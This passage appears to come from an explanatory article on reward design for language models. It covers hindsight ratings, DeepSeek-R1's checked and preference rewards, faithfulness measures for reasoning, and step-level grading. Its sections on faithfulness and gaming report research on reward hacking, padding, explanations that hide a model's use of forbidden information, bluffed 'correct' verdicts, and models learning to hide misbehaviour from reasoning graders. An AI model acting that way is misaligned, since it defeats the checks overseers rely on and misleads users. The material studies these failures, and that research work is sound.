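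γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight. The calculation assumes that the rater sees what really happens, so it doesn't cover an inaccurate simulation.

Liang and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, as the customer, the simulator and the rater during training. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two finished chatbots. They scored each outcome as −1 if the person bought a product that lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

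| Result for human shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returning the product | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings could not show which one gave them better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating was not significantly related to the value of what they bought, but for the other chatbot it was. This is a large improvement, and the clearest among the methods here.

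The study shows that hindsight improved the chatbot, but it is only indirect evidence that hindsight would improve human labels, because the training used no human ratings. The researchers checked the simulated rater against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people each, and it agreed with the majority every time. That is a small sample, and all the scenarios were about shopping.

The extra work is mostly computing. Each experiment used 11,000 comparisons, which took more than two days to generate. Waiting for real consequences would take longer and could expose people to harm from bad advice.

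Hindsight also fails when raters learn only part of the outcome. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model without mentioning a $770 model that also had them. The customer would find that the racks were adjustable and be satisfied, without learning about the cheaper machine. By the researchers' measure, the purchase was worth about 0.81 instead of 1. Showing raters the features and prices of all three products would let them see what the chatbot left out.

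Simulating the result of an answer is easy in a shop with a complete table of products. But to show a teacher what happens after ordering three buses, the simulator would have to work out that one of the 145 people has no seat. If a developer could rely on the simulator to do that, they could also use it to check the answer directly.

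## DeepSeek-R1: checked answers for reasoning, preferences for the rest

A program can check a model's arithmetic by comparing its number with the right one, so a developer doesn't need a simulator. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied almost entirely on such checks to train a model to reason, and then had to decide how to handle requests the checks couldn't cover. It described two models, R1-Zero and R1, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), posted online that January. *Nature* published a revised version in September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement on the training data and on what went wrong.

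### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text. The company skipped the usual training on example answers because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and because written solutions often leave out the points where the writer checks a step. V3-Base's training text still included a great deal of human-written mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models.

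The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, following a prompt that told it to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program then scored each attempt:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the stored one and 0 if it didn't. For programming problems, it came from running the program against tests. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside its tags. The two rewards had equal weight, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

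The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the bus problem, and the format reward is also worth 1.

| Attempt | Answer | Uses the tags | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (right) | Yes | 2 | +1.41 |
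| 2 | 4 (right) | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 (wrong) | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 (wrong) | No | 0 | −1.41 |

The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Training makes attempt 1 more probable and attempt 4 less probable. Attempts 2 and 3 tie, so at this stage a right answer in the wrong layout gets the same reward as a wrong answer in the right layout.

This changes once the model has learned to use the tags. If all four attempts use them and only one is right, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Removing the format reward would give the same advantages, because it now adds the same amount to every attempt's reward and to the average.

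In the van game, the advantage compared a move with the best possible one, so it could never be above 0. Here it compares an attempt with the average of the model's attempts in the same group, so any attempt that beats that average has an advantage above 0. If all four attempts are right and use the tags, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. But when a rater has to choose between two right answers, the reward model still learns something about style from the choice.

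One advantage applies to the whole attempt. If attempt 1 reached 4 through two mistakes that canceled out, training would reinforce both mistakes.

### Accuracy, and a change in manner

The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The revised version gives a final figure of 77.9%. Both report 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. Human contestants averaged 37.8%.

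The model's reasoning also changed, although no reward was given for this. It grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. The model hardly used "wait" early in training but used it often after about step 8,000 of 10,400. Rewarding the result can therefore change the method a great deal. If attempts in which the model rechecked its steps were right more often than others in their group, training would have made rechecking more common.

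Some of the extra length may come from GRPO itself, which later research found to be biased toward longer responses, according to Verma's practical guide *What Broke & Why*. More frequent use of "wait" also doesn't show that the written reasoning is faithful.

### The case against a learned judge

DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for final answers or for individual steps. It said that models tend to game a learned reward model during long training, and that retraining the reward model in response takes computing power and complicates the process.

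The supplement supports the first reason with a graph from a run that used DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while performance on programming-contest problems fell. But DeepSeek had trained this reward model only on questions that didn't involve reasoning. The graph therefore shows that training a model to raise a general helpfulness score can damage its programming, but not what would happen with a reward model trained to recognize correct programs. In the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, training against a general reward model made answers more accurate once the judge could see the story.

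### Making the reasoning readable

A program that checks only the final number gives the answer 4 the same reward whatever language the reasoning is in. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through, and DeepSeek found its output hard to read. But ARC Prize, an organization that tests models on abstract puzzles, reported little to no evidence of these problems in its own tests.

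For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base with several thousand example solutions. It kept R1-Zero's attempts that had right answers and a readable format. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

In the supplement, DeepSeek calls the motivation "primarily product-driven". Users tend to find reasoning more engaging in the first person, so R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users". Some of the bus raters took the numbered steps as a sign of sound arithmetic, and the word "I" could affect readers in a similar way.

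DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words of the reasoning in the target language / all words of the reasoning

If the target language is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the language reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. A right answer with half its reasoning in Chinese would still score higher than a wrong answer entirely in English, with 1.5 against 1.0 before adding the format reward.

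However, the language reward has much more influence when all the attempts are right. Suppose four right answers use the tags, and their language rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.96. GRPO divides the tiny differences between rewards by their standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the first three attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the last gets −1.73. GRPO therefore penalizes the last attempt for a few foreign words exactly as much as it would if all four were entirely in English and the last answer were wrong.

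To measure how much the language reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a much smaller model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept its language consistent and its mathematics scores about the same, but made it slightly worse at programming. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable output. The effect on the full-size R1 may be different, since the test didn't include it.

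### Preferences, late and briefly

R1's training alternated between examples and rewards. The revised paper reports R1's scores after each stage, including scores on two tests in which the language model GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
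| After rewards for checked answers and language | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After about 800,000 further examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After the last stage, including preference rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

R1's training started from V3-Base, not from R1-Zero. When R1 scored 59.0, it had been trained on a few thousand readable solutions but not yet with rewards. The 19-point gap therefore doesn't mean that readable examples made R1-Zero worse.

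In the last stage, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning and added two reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of DeepSeek's language models, DeepSeek-V3, rated these pairs, although DeepSeek describes the reward model as capturing human preferences. V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear average preference. It also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long answers. The safety model learned from a separate set of responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

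The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary written for the user, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. The safety reward model scored the reasoning as well, since harmful content could appear there too. The helpfulness reward could still affect the reasoning indirectly, because GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole output.

This last stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead the model to game them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, offers a further explanation: preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

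Scores for open-ended requests rose in this stage by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, while mathematics improved slightly. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may come from training for the benchmark itself, because V3 had judged the training pairs with Arena-Hard's prompt format. The stage also included more training on checked answers and on following instructions, so we can't attribute all the gains to the preference rewards. Human voters liked the finished model, which tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking on January 24, 2025.

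### What a program can check

DeepSeek divided its training questions by whether a program could check the answer. About 80,000 questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic got rule-based rewards, and the reward models scored the answers to 66,000 general requests. The science questions were all multiple-choice, which made their answers trivial to check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check.

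An outside researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains the division by saying that people's reading preferences are subjective, while math and code have answers that can be verified. This explanation fits creative writing and role-play, but the general requests also included factual questions, which could go to the helpfulness model in R1's training.

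The programs also rewarded how an answer was written, not just its result. They scored the tags and the language of the reasoning, much as a program scored whether every sentence of the goldfish poem started with g.

| | A program computes the reward | A person or reward model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the result | The final number matches; the code passes its tests | The factual answer is right; the proof is valid |
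| Concerns the manner | The reasoning is inside the tags; the words are in one language | The tone is kind; the explanation is easy to follow |

A rule about an answer's style is often easier to write than one about its result. Counting English words, for example, takes only a few lines of code. Verma's guide says that imitation teaches a model form, preference training teaches it taste, and checked rewards teach it judgment. The language reward doesn't fit this scheme, because it used a program to teach form in order to suit readers' taste.

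A computed reward for style can also fail to serve its purpose. If 20 of the 200 words in a piece of reasoning are Chinese, adding 200 words of English filler raises the language reward from 0.90 to 0.95 but makes the reasoning harder to read.

R1 is therefore only limited evidence about preference rewards. It shows that one company could build a strong reasoning model by checking answers with a program, and that it trusted its reward models for only a few hundred steps. DeepSeek never tried the same questions with human raters in place of the answer check, so R1 doesn't show that preferences necessarily reward method and style over results.

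### The division in 2026

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases to set the reward for tasks whose answers are easy to verify. For other tasks, it no longer uses reward models that give only a single learned score. Instead, it writes rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and has a language model reason about each response before scoring it.

The model that writes the responses also grades them, and DeepSeek trains it on both tasks together. The report says this gives very robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations. But if a model wrongly answers that three buses are enough for 145 people, it may well make the same mistake when it grades that answer.

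DeepSeek also separates the kinds of training more than it did for R1. It trains specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, each with its own rewards. A single final model then learns from more than ten of these specialists by writing its own responses and learning to match the specialists' word probabilities. This replaces the stage in which earlier DeepSeek models trained on several kinds of reward at once. The specialists' training still includes computed rewards for manner, in the form of length penalties that vary with how much reasoning the user wants.

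GLM-5, another openly documented model from 2026, also uses written criteria for requests that a program can't check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists the criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-play data: following instructions, expressiveness, creativity, coherence, and consistency over long conversations. Expressiveness is a large part of what a user wants from role-play, but in a plan for the school buses, it could easily earn points that should depend on correct arithmetic. The survey adds that companies often document such criteria only in part.

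## What each reward does to faithfulness, and how automatic checks are gamed

R1-Zero learned to recheck its steps although nothing rewarded it for doing so. Its written reasoning may still not show how it reached each answer, because it may have settled on the answer before writing any of the steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for this in small models they trained with answer checks, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

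### Two measures of written reasoning

Their first measure, causal importance, is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, make the model answer there, and record p_k, the probability it gives to the answer it reached with the full reasoning. With all T tokens in place, that probability is p_T. The score averages the difference over every possible cut:

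causal importance = (1/T) × [ JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T) ]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability p_k of "yes" and the other with p_T. It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a model solves the bus problem in four steps, and we treat each step as one token. If the probability of answering 4 is 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.99 after the successive steps, causal importance is about 0.35 (with natural logarithms). If the probability is already 0.97 after the first step and ends at 0.99, causal importance is close to 0, because the remaining steps made almost no difference to the answer.

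But a model could also score low because it worked out the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spent the rest checking it. If its probability of the final answer jumped from 0.10 to 0.99 at that point, its score would be only about 0.05, even though the first tenth was essential.

The second measure, sufficiency, is whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. They tell it to follow the steps and add nothing of its own. The score is 1 if it gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. "Add 137 and 8, divide by 48 and round up" should score 1, while "work out how many people are going, then how many buses they need" should score 0.

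Sufficient reasoning can still be wrong. Response A's steps lead to three buses whether or not the reader has seen the question.

### Training on forty puzzles

Reasoning Gym contains more than 100 kinds of puzzles that a program can score. Yu and colleagues chose 40 of them, mostly ones that Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from 2024, could already solve some of the time. They trained the model on 20,000 examples of each with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

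Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. These results show that answer checks can't be relied on to improve reasoning, but not that they generally make it worse, since neither measure fell on a majority of tasks.

In one task, the model had to apply operations such as mirroring and cropping to a grid of numbers. Its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In the most extreme example, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, was trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end, its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from the instructions.

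On these puzzles, causal importance and sufficiency improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. That isn't a general threshold. On the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the puzzles without reasoning, so they trained it again with the same settings but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately finished about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that reasoned finished 18 points more accurate.

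Training without any reasoning did not hurt accuracy. This makes it less likely that the low scores have an innocent explanation, namely that the first tenth of the reasoning was essential. That explanation is still possible, because a model that must answer immediately could learn a different way to solve the puzzle.

More tasks also ended with high sufficiency when the model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen than when it was a 1.5-billion-parameter version, with which most tasks ended with low scores on both measures. All of these models are small by current standards, and a larger model on a harder problem may depend on its reasoning much more.

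### Teaching or rewarding useful reasoning

One remedy was to train the model on good reasoning first. For eight tasks where both measures had ended near 0, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write solutions as if for a student. They trained Qwen to imitate the steps, without the final answers, and then trained it with the answer check as before.

| Example solutions | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
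|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without examples and roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. o3-mini was instructed to teach, so its solutions may not describe how it solved the puzzles itself. But the smaller model learned to write steps that its own answers depended on.

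The other remedy was to add one of the measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

With a weight of 1, both measures rose, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer check alone. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. A model could get a high sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained under a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question. A model might also raise its causal importance by leaving the deciding step until last, since any cut before that step would then change the answer.

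This added reward is for how the model does the task. When the model can solve a puzzle without reasoning, a reward for the right answer doesn't encourage it to write steps that affect its answer.

### Correct reasoning and faithful reasoning

A more hopeful claim comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that rewarding right answers also encourages correct reasoning, even though the program never checks it. Let c be the share of a model's attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a right answer when the reasoning is correct, and β the chance when it is flawed. With many attempts per question, the average GRPO advantages approach

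correct reasoning: (1 − c) × (α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −c × (α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the attempts have correct reasoning, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, these come to +0.61 and −0.61. Training then makes correct reasoning more common. The result depends on α being greater than β, and the paper acknowledges that this can fail when a mistaken habit happens to give the right answer.

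As evidence, they used two years of the AIME mathematics competition to test a 32-billion-parameter model before and after such training, with another language model checking the reasoning. The trained model was more likely to produce at least one attempt with both a right answer and correct reasoning, even when each model had up to 1,024 attempts. But many of the right answers it gave during training still came from reasoning with flawed steps.

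Reasoning can be correct without being faithful. A model might have memorized that the bus problem's answer is 4 and write out correct arithmetic that had no influence on its answer. Another might actually divide 145 by 48, round down, and answer 3, so its reasoning would be faithful but wrong. Checking the arithmetic shows which derivation is correct, but finding out whether the answer depended on the derivation requires an intervention, such as cutting the reasoning short.

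The formula from Wen, Liu and colleagues also suggests why the puzzle results were mixed. If a model can solve a puzzle without reasoning, right answers follow good and bad reasoning equally often. Then α equals β, both average advantages are 0, and the reward favors neither kind of reasoning. In competition mathematics, a model rarely gets the right answer without the right steps, so α is well above β. This would explain why reasoning improved on MATH while a futoshiki solver could succeed with a placeholder in place of reasoning. Confirming it would require measuring α and β on the puzzles.

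### Explanations under a preference reward

Raters and reward models read the explanation but can't see what produced the answer, so a plausible explanation can earn as much reward as a true one, or more if the truth is that the model broke a rule. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) created two such situations for Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first, called Math Book, the model had to solve an algebra problem. The prompt contained solved problems, including that one, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the second, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence, such as one about a client and a toolmaker, and was told not to rely on stereotypes about jobs.

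The researchers then removed the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or "toolmaker" with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the right or stereotyped answer only when the information was present and didn't mention using it. Before any preference training, having the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 points, but the model mentioned using it only 1.6 points more often.

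Ferreira and colleagues had two existing reward models rank the model's responses, and used the best and worst for direct preference training. The larger reward model, which they examined more closely, tended to give right answers high scores when the explanation didn't mention the solutions, and lower scores when it mentioned using them.

| Test and way of choosing the answer | Unfaithful before training | After, smaller reward model | After, larger reward model |
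|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, single answer | 24.8% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Math Book, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| Pronouns, single answer | 13.7% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

The share of unfaithful explanations rose in six of the eight comparisons. It fell on the pronoun test with the smaller reward model, so the effect depends on what a particular reward model scores highly.

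Using the larger reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, without further training, raised accuracy on Math Book from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the benefit of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so most of the improvement came from choosing better mathematics rather than from more copying. The pronoun test gives clearer evidence of unfaithfulness, because the effect of naming a job on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

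A program that checked only the final answer would give a copied solution the same reward whether or not the model admitted copying it, so the model would have no reason to either disclose or hide its method. The reward models in this experiment penalized the admission. They were supposed to enforce an instruction about method, but they could only judge what the model wrote about its method.

To give the reward models more evidence, Ferreira and colleagues reran each question without the forbidden information. If the model no longer gave the right or stereotyped answer, they added a confession to the original response that it had used that information, and then had the reward model score it. With the larger reward model and single answers, unfaithful explanations fell from 20.8% to 12.3% on the pronoun test and from 27.2% to 23.6% on Math Book. The method requires developers to know in advance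 which information to remove.

Penalizing a model when its visible reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals misbehavior can teach it to leave out the evidence and keep misbehaving. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the chain of thought. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research discusses OpenAI training in which graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis of the effects.

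### How models game automatic checks

A response can pass a check on how it is written without answering the request. For example, a model asked for the poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with g could pass by writing "Go. Go. Go." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Three language models judging its answers gave this one 2.00 out of 10. When the same request didn't include the rule about numbers, its answer got 9.33.

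Yoon and colleagues then trained models in five configurations with such checks as the reward. On average, the share of responses that satisfied the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. This is the mistake that the old maxim warns against, but it came from automatic checks rather than human raters.

Their remedy measures how probable the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be very improbable as an explanation. A response gets a small bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint and its probability falls between those of two reference answers from the model before training, one written with the constraints and one without. It gets no reward if its probability is above that range, because rewarding high probability alone had led to repetitive text. The remedy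 kept quality at 4.59, but 34.6% of responses satisfied the constraints, which gave up more than half of the improvement.

A program that does read explanations can reward padding much as a human rater does. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, had a model explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action. Because the rules are code, the researchers could compute exactly which features of the situation determined each decision and score the explanation against them. They compared this exact score with weaker checks. One of these tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed.

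Training against that weak check raised its score to 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Training against the weak check did some damage in all ten replications, though the amount varied. Training on the exact score raised that score to an average of 0.871. The exact score compares explanations with the rules' reasons rather than the model's own, so it measures whether explanations are correct, not whether they are faithful.

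Another weak check scored only the word "allow" or "block". The model soon got that word right every time, so its answers all earned the same reward, as with four correct answers to the bus problem. GRPO learns from differences in reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

### Verdicts that nobody can check

Sometimes a program can confirm only one of two possible verdicts. If a model says that a piece of code has a bug and supplies an input that should make it fail, a program can check by running the code on that input. But passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the code is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what models learn when the answer "correct" earns a reward of b without a check, while "buggy" earns r only if the supplied input makes the code fail.

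Suppose a model finds a working example in a fraction p of its attempts on buggy code. Reporting a bug then pays p × r on average, and falsely saying "correct" always pays b. As a first approximation, training favors honesty when

p × r / b > 1

One coding model began with p at 0.735. If r, the reward for a working example, and b are both 1, this model gets more reward for calling buggy code correct than for answering honestly. With b still at 1, r has to exceed 1.36 before the honest answer gets more reward. A very large r causes the opposite problem. When p × r / b was 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

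Practice can change p. Just below the threshold, at 0.95, four training runs on logic puzzles became less honest at first. They then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, because the model got better at producing evidence that the checker accepted. In four comparison runs, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all four, because better evidence no longer increased the reward.

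Bottman and Oblomkov call the false verdicts bluffs partly because, in one set of logic puzzles, a simple test of the model's internal activations could still identify the true verdict after the model's answers had stopped being honest.

### Which mistakes training amplifies

The damage a checker's errors do can depend on whether it accepts the same wrong answer across many problems, not just on its error rate. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, but runs varied so much that it may not have risen at all. With a higher learning rate,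 it rose sharply.

The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a particular wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on others, while rejecting it makes the model less likely to. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to first fix the mistakes a model repeats across problems. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart.

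Raters' tastes may be especially easy to amplify for the same reason, since a preference for bold type affects answers on every subject, while a mistake in an answer key affects only one problem. This is an extrapolation from a very small model.

### Detecting the two kinds of gaming

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) associates preference rewards mainly with exploiting surface features such as length, politeness and formatting. It associates verifiable rewards with guesses and invented reasoning behind answers that pass the check. The experiments suggest different ways to look for each problem.

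| Source of the reward | What a model can exploit | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater or reward model | Tastes, and errors that readers miss | Compare approval with known answers; vary the style while keeping the content |
| Check of the final answer | Flawed or irrelevant reasoning | Check the steps; cut the reasoning short |
| Check of written constraints | Whatever the rule leaves out | Read the response |
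| Check that can confirm only one verdict | The verdict that needs no evidence | Test the model on cases with known answers |

Developers can often test an automatic check before training begins. Arunkumar and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of explanations whose quality they knew. The check that read only the decision ranked the worse explanation higher about half the time, no better than chance, and the check that padding could fool made the same mistake about a fifth of the time. The same test works on human raters, but it costs more and requires examples with errors that the raters might miss.

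Reading a few responses is often enough to catch a model that games a constraint check, because its reward didn't train it to make output like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," look like a good explanation. Reading works much less well when the reward came from raters, since the model has learned to produce what readers approve of. In the disputed reading experiment, only an answer key exposed the wrong answers that people had accepted. An unfaithful explanation of a right answer can pass both checks. Detecting it requires changing what the model sees or cutting its reasoning short, then checking whether the answer changes.

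## Grading the reasoning itself, from school arithmetic to proofs

Someone has to read a model's steps to tell whether they are right, and developers can use the reader's marks as a process reward. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared such rewards with rewards for the final answer. Its models are much weaker than today's, but its way of counting errors is still useful.

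### Marking the first wrong step

The DeepMind researchers used the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Raters saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step in the model's solution with a major mistake. The instructions defined this as a step that states something incorrect, or that someone would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later steps counted as incorrect.

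In Response A to the bus problem, the rater would accept the addition and the division but mark the step that rounds 3.02 down to 3 as wrong. A process reward would give credit for the first two steps.

Uesato and colleagues measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got 12. A check of the final answer would accept this solution, but it counts towards trace error because the statement about days is false.

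Some models started with five worked examples in the prompt. They wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on the ones with the right answer, and repeated the process. Others started by imitating GSM8K's human-written solutions. In the step-rewarded system, a reward model, trained on the raters' marks, scored 96 candidates for each next step, and the system kept the highest-scoring one. The language model then trained on the resulting solutions.

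For the final test, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Starting point and training | Final choice | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Human solutions only | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Five examples, then final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
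| Five examples, then a reward model trained on final answers | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on steps | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

When no reward model was used, the model trained on final answers had nearly the same final-answer error as the one trained to imitate human solutions. But it had a much higher trace error, meaning more mistakes in its reasoning, which would matter to a pupil trying to learn from its steps.

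The fall in trace error from 12.4% to 3.8% may not be due to step rewards, because the step-rewarded system also started from human solutions. A model with the same start that trained on final answers did just as well, at 3.7%. So this comparison doesn't show that rewarding steps helps once a model has learned from good examples. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires process feedback or a reward model that imitates it, which is still defensible because they count imitating human solutions as process feedback. But they also give 12.4% as the best trace error for any model trained directly on final answers, which is inconsistent with their own 3.7%.

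The ranges show that people often disagree about whether a step is wrong, even in school arithmetic. The low figure is the share of solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high figure is the share in which at least one did. For the system at 12.4%, both raters found a mistake in about 4 of 200 solutions, and at least one did in about 46.

### What final answers teach about steps

The reward model behind the 5.5% figure was trained without labels for individual steps. It learned to predict, after each step, whether the whole solution would reach the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed 85% of the time with the raters' step labels, but only 77% of the time with labels based on the final answer.

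Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. Response A suggests another reason. It ends in 3, so a label based on the final answer marks even its addition as incorrect. A reward model that has read only the addition can't predict the bad rounding, so it will probably approve the step, as a rater would. The researchers also collected step labels on problems the model usually got wrong, so many of the labeled solutions were probably like this one.

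They warn that the finding may not hold for tasks where a bad method can get a good result, such as when a chatbot manipulates users into reporting more satisfaction. If raters judge each action by itself, a model gains nothing by changing what users will like later. But the raters then have to foresee any later harm themselves, and the feedback behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update had this weakness.

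In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues also used step-by-step feedback to train a reward model. In most such work, the reasoning is still a means to an answer that someone could check separately.

### When the reasoning is the result

Suppose the teacher asks for a proof that three buses aren't enough. Response B's explanation, that 145 people need seats and three buses hold only 144, is now the whole result. Rewarding valid reasoning in a proof rewards what the user asked for, so the maxim about rewarding what to achieve and not how to achieve it is no reason to avoid doing so.

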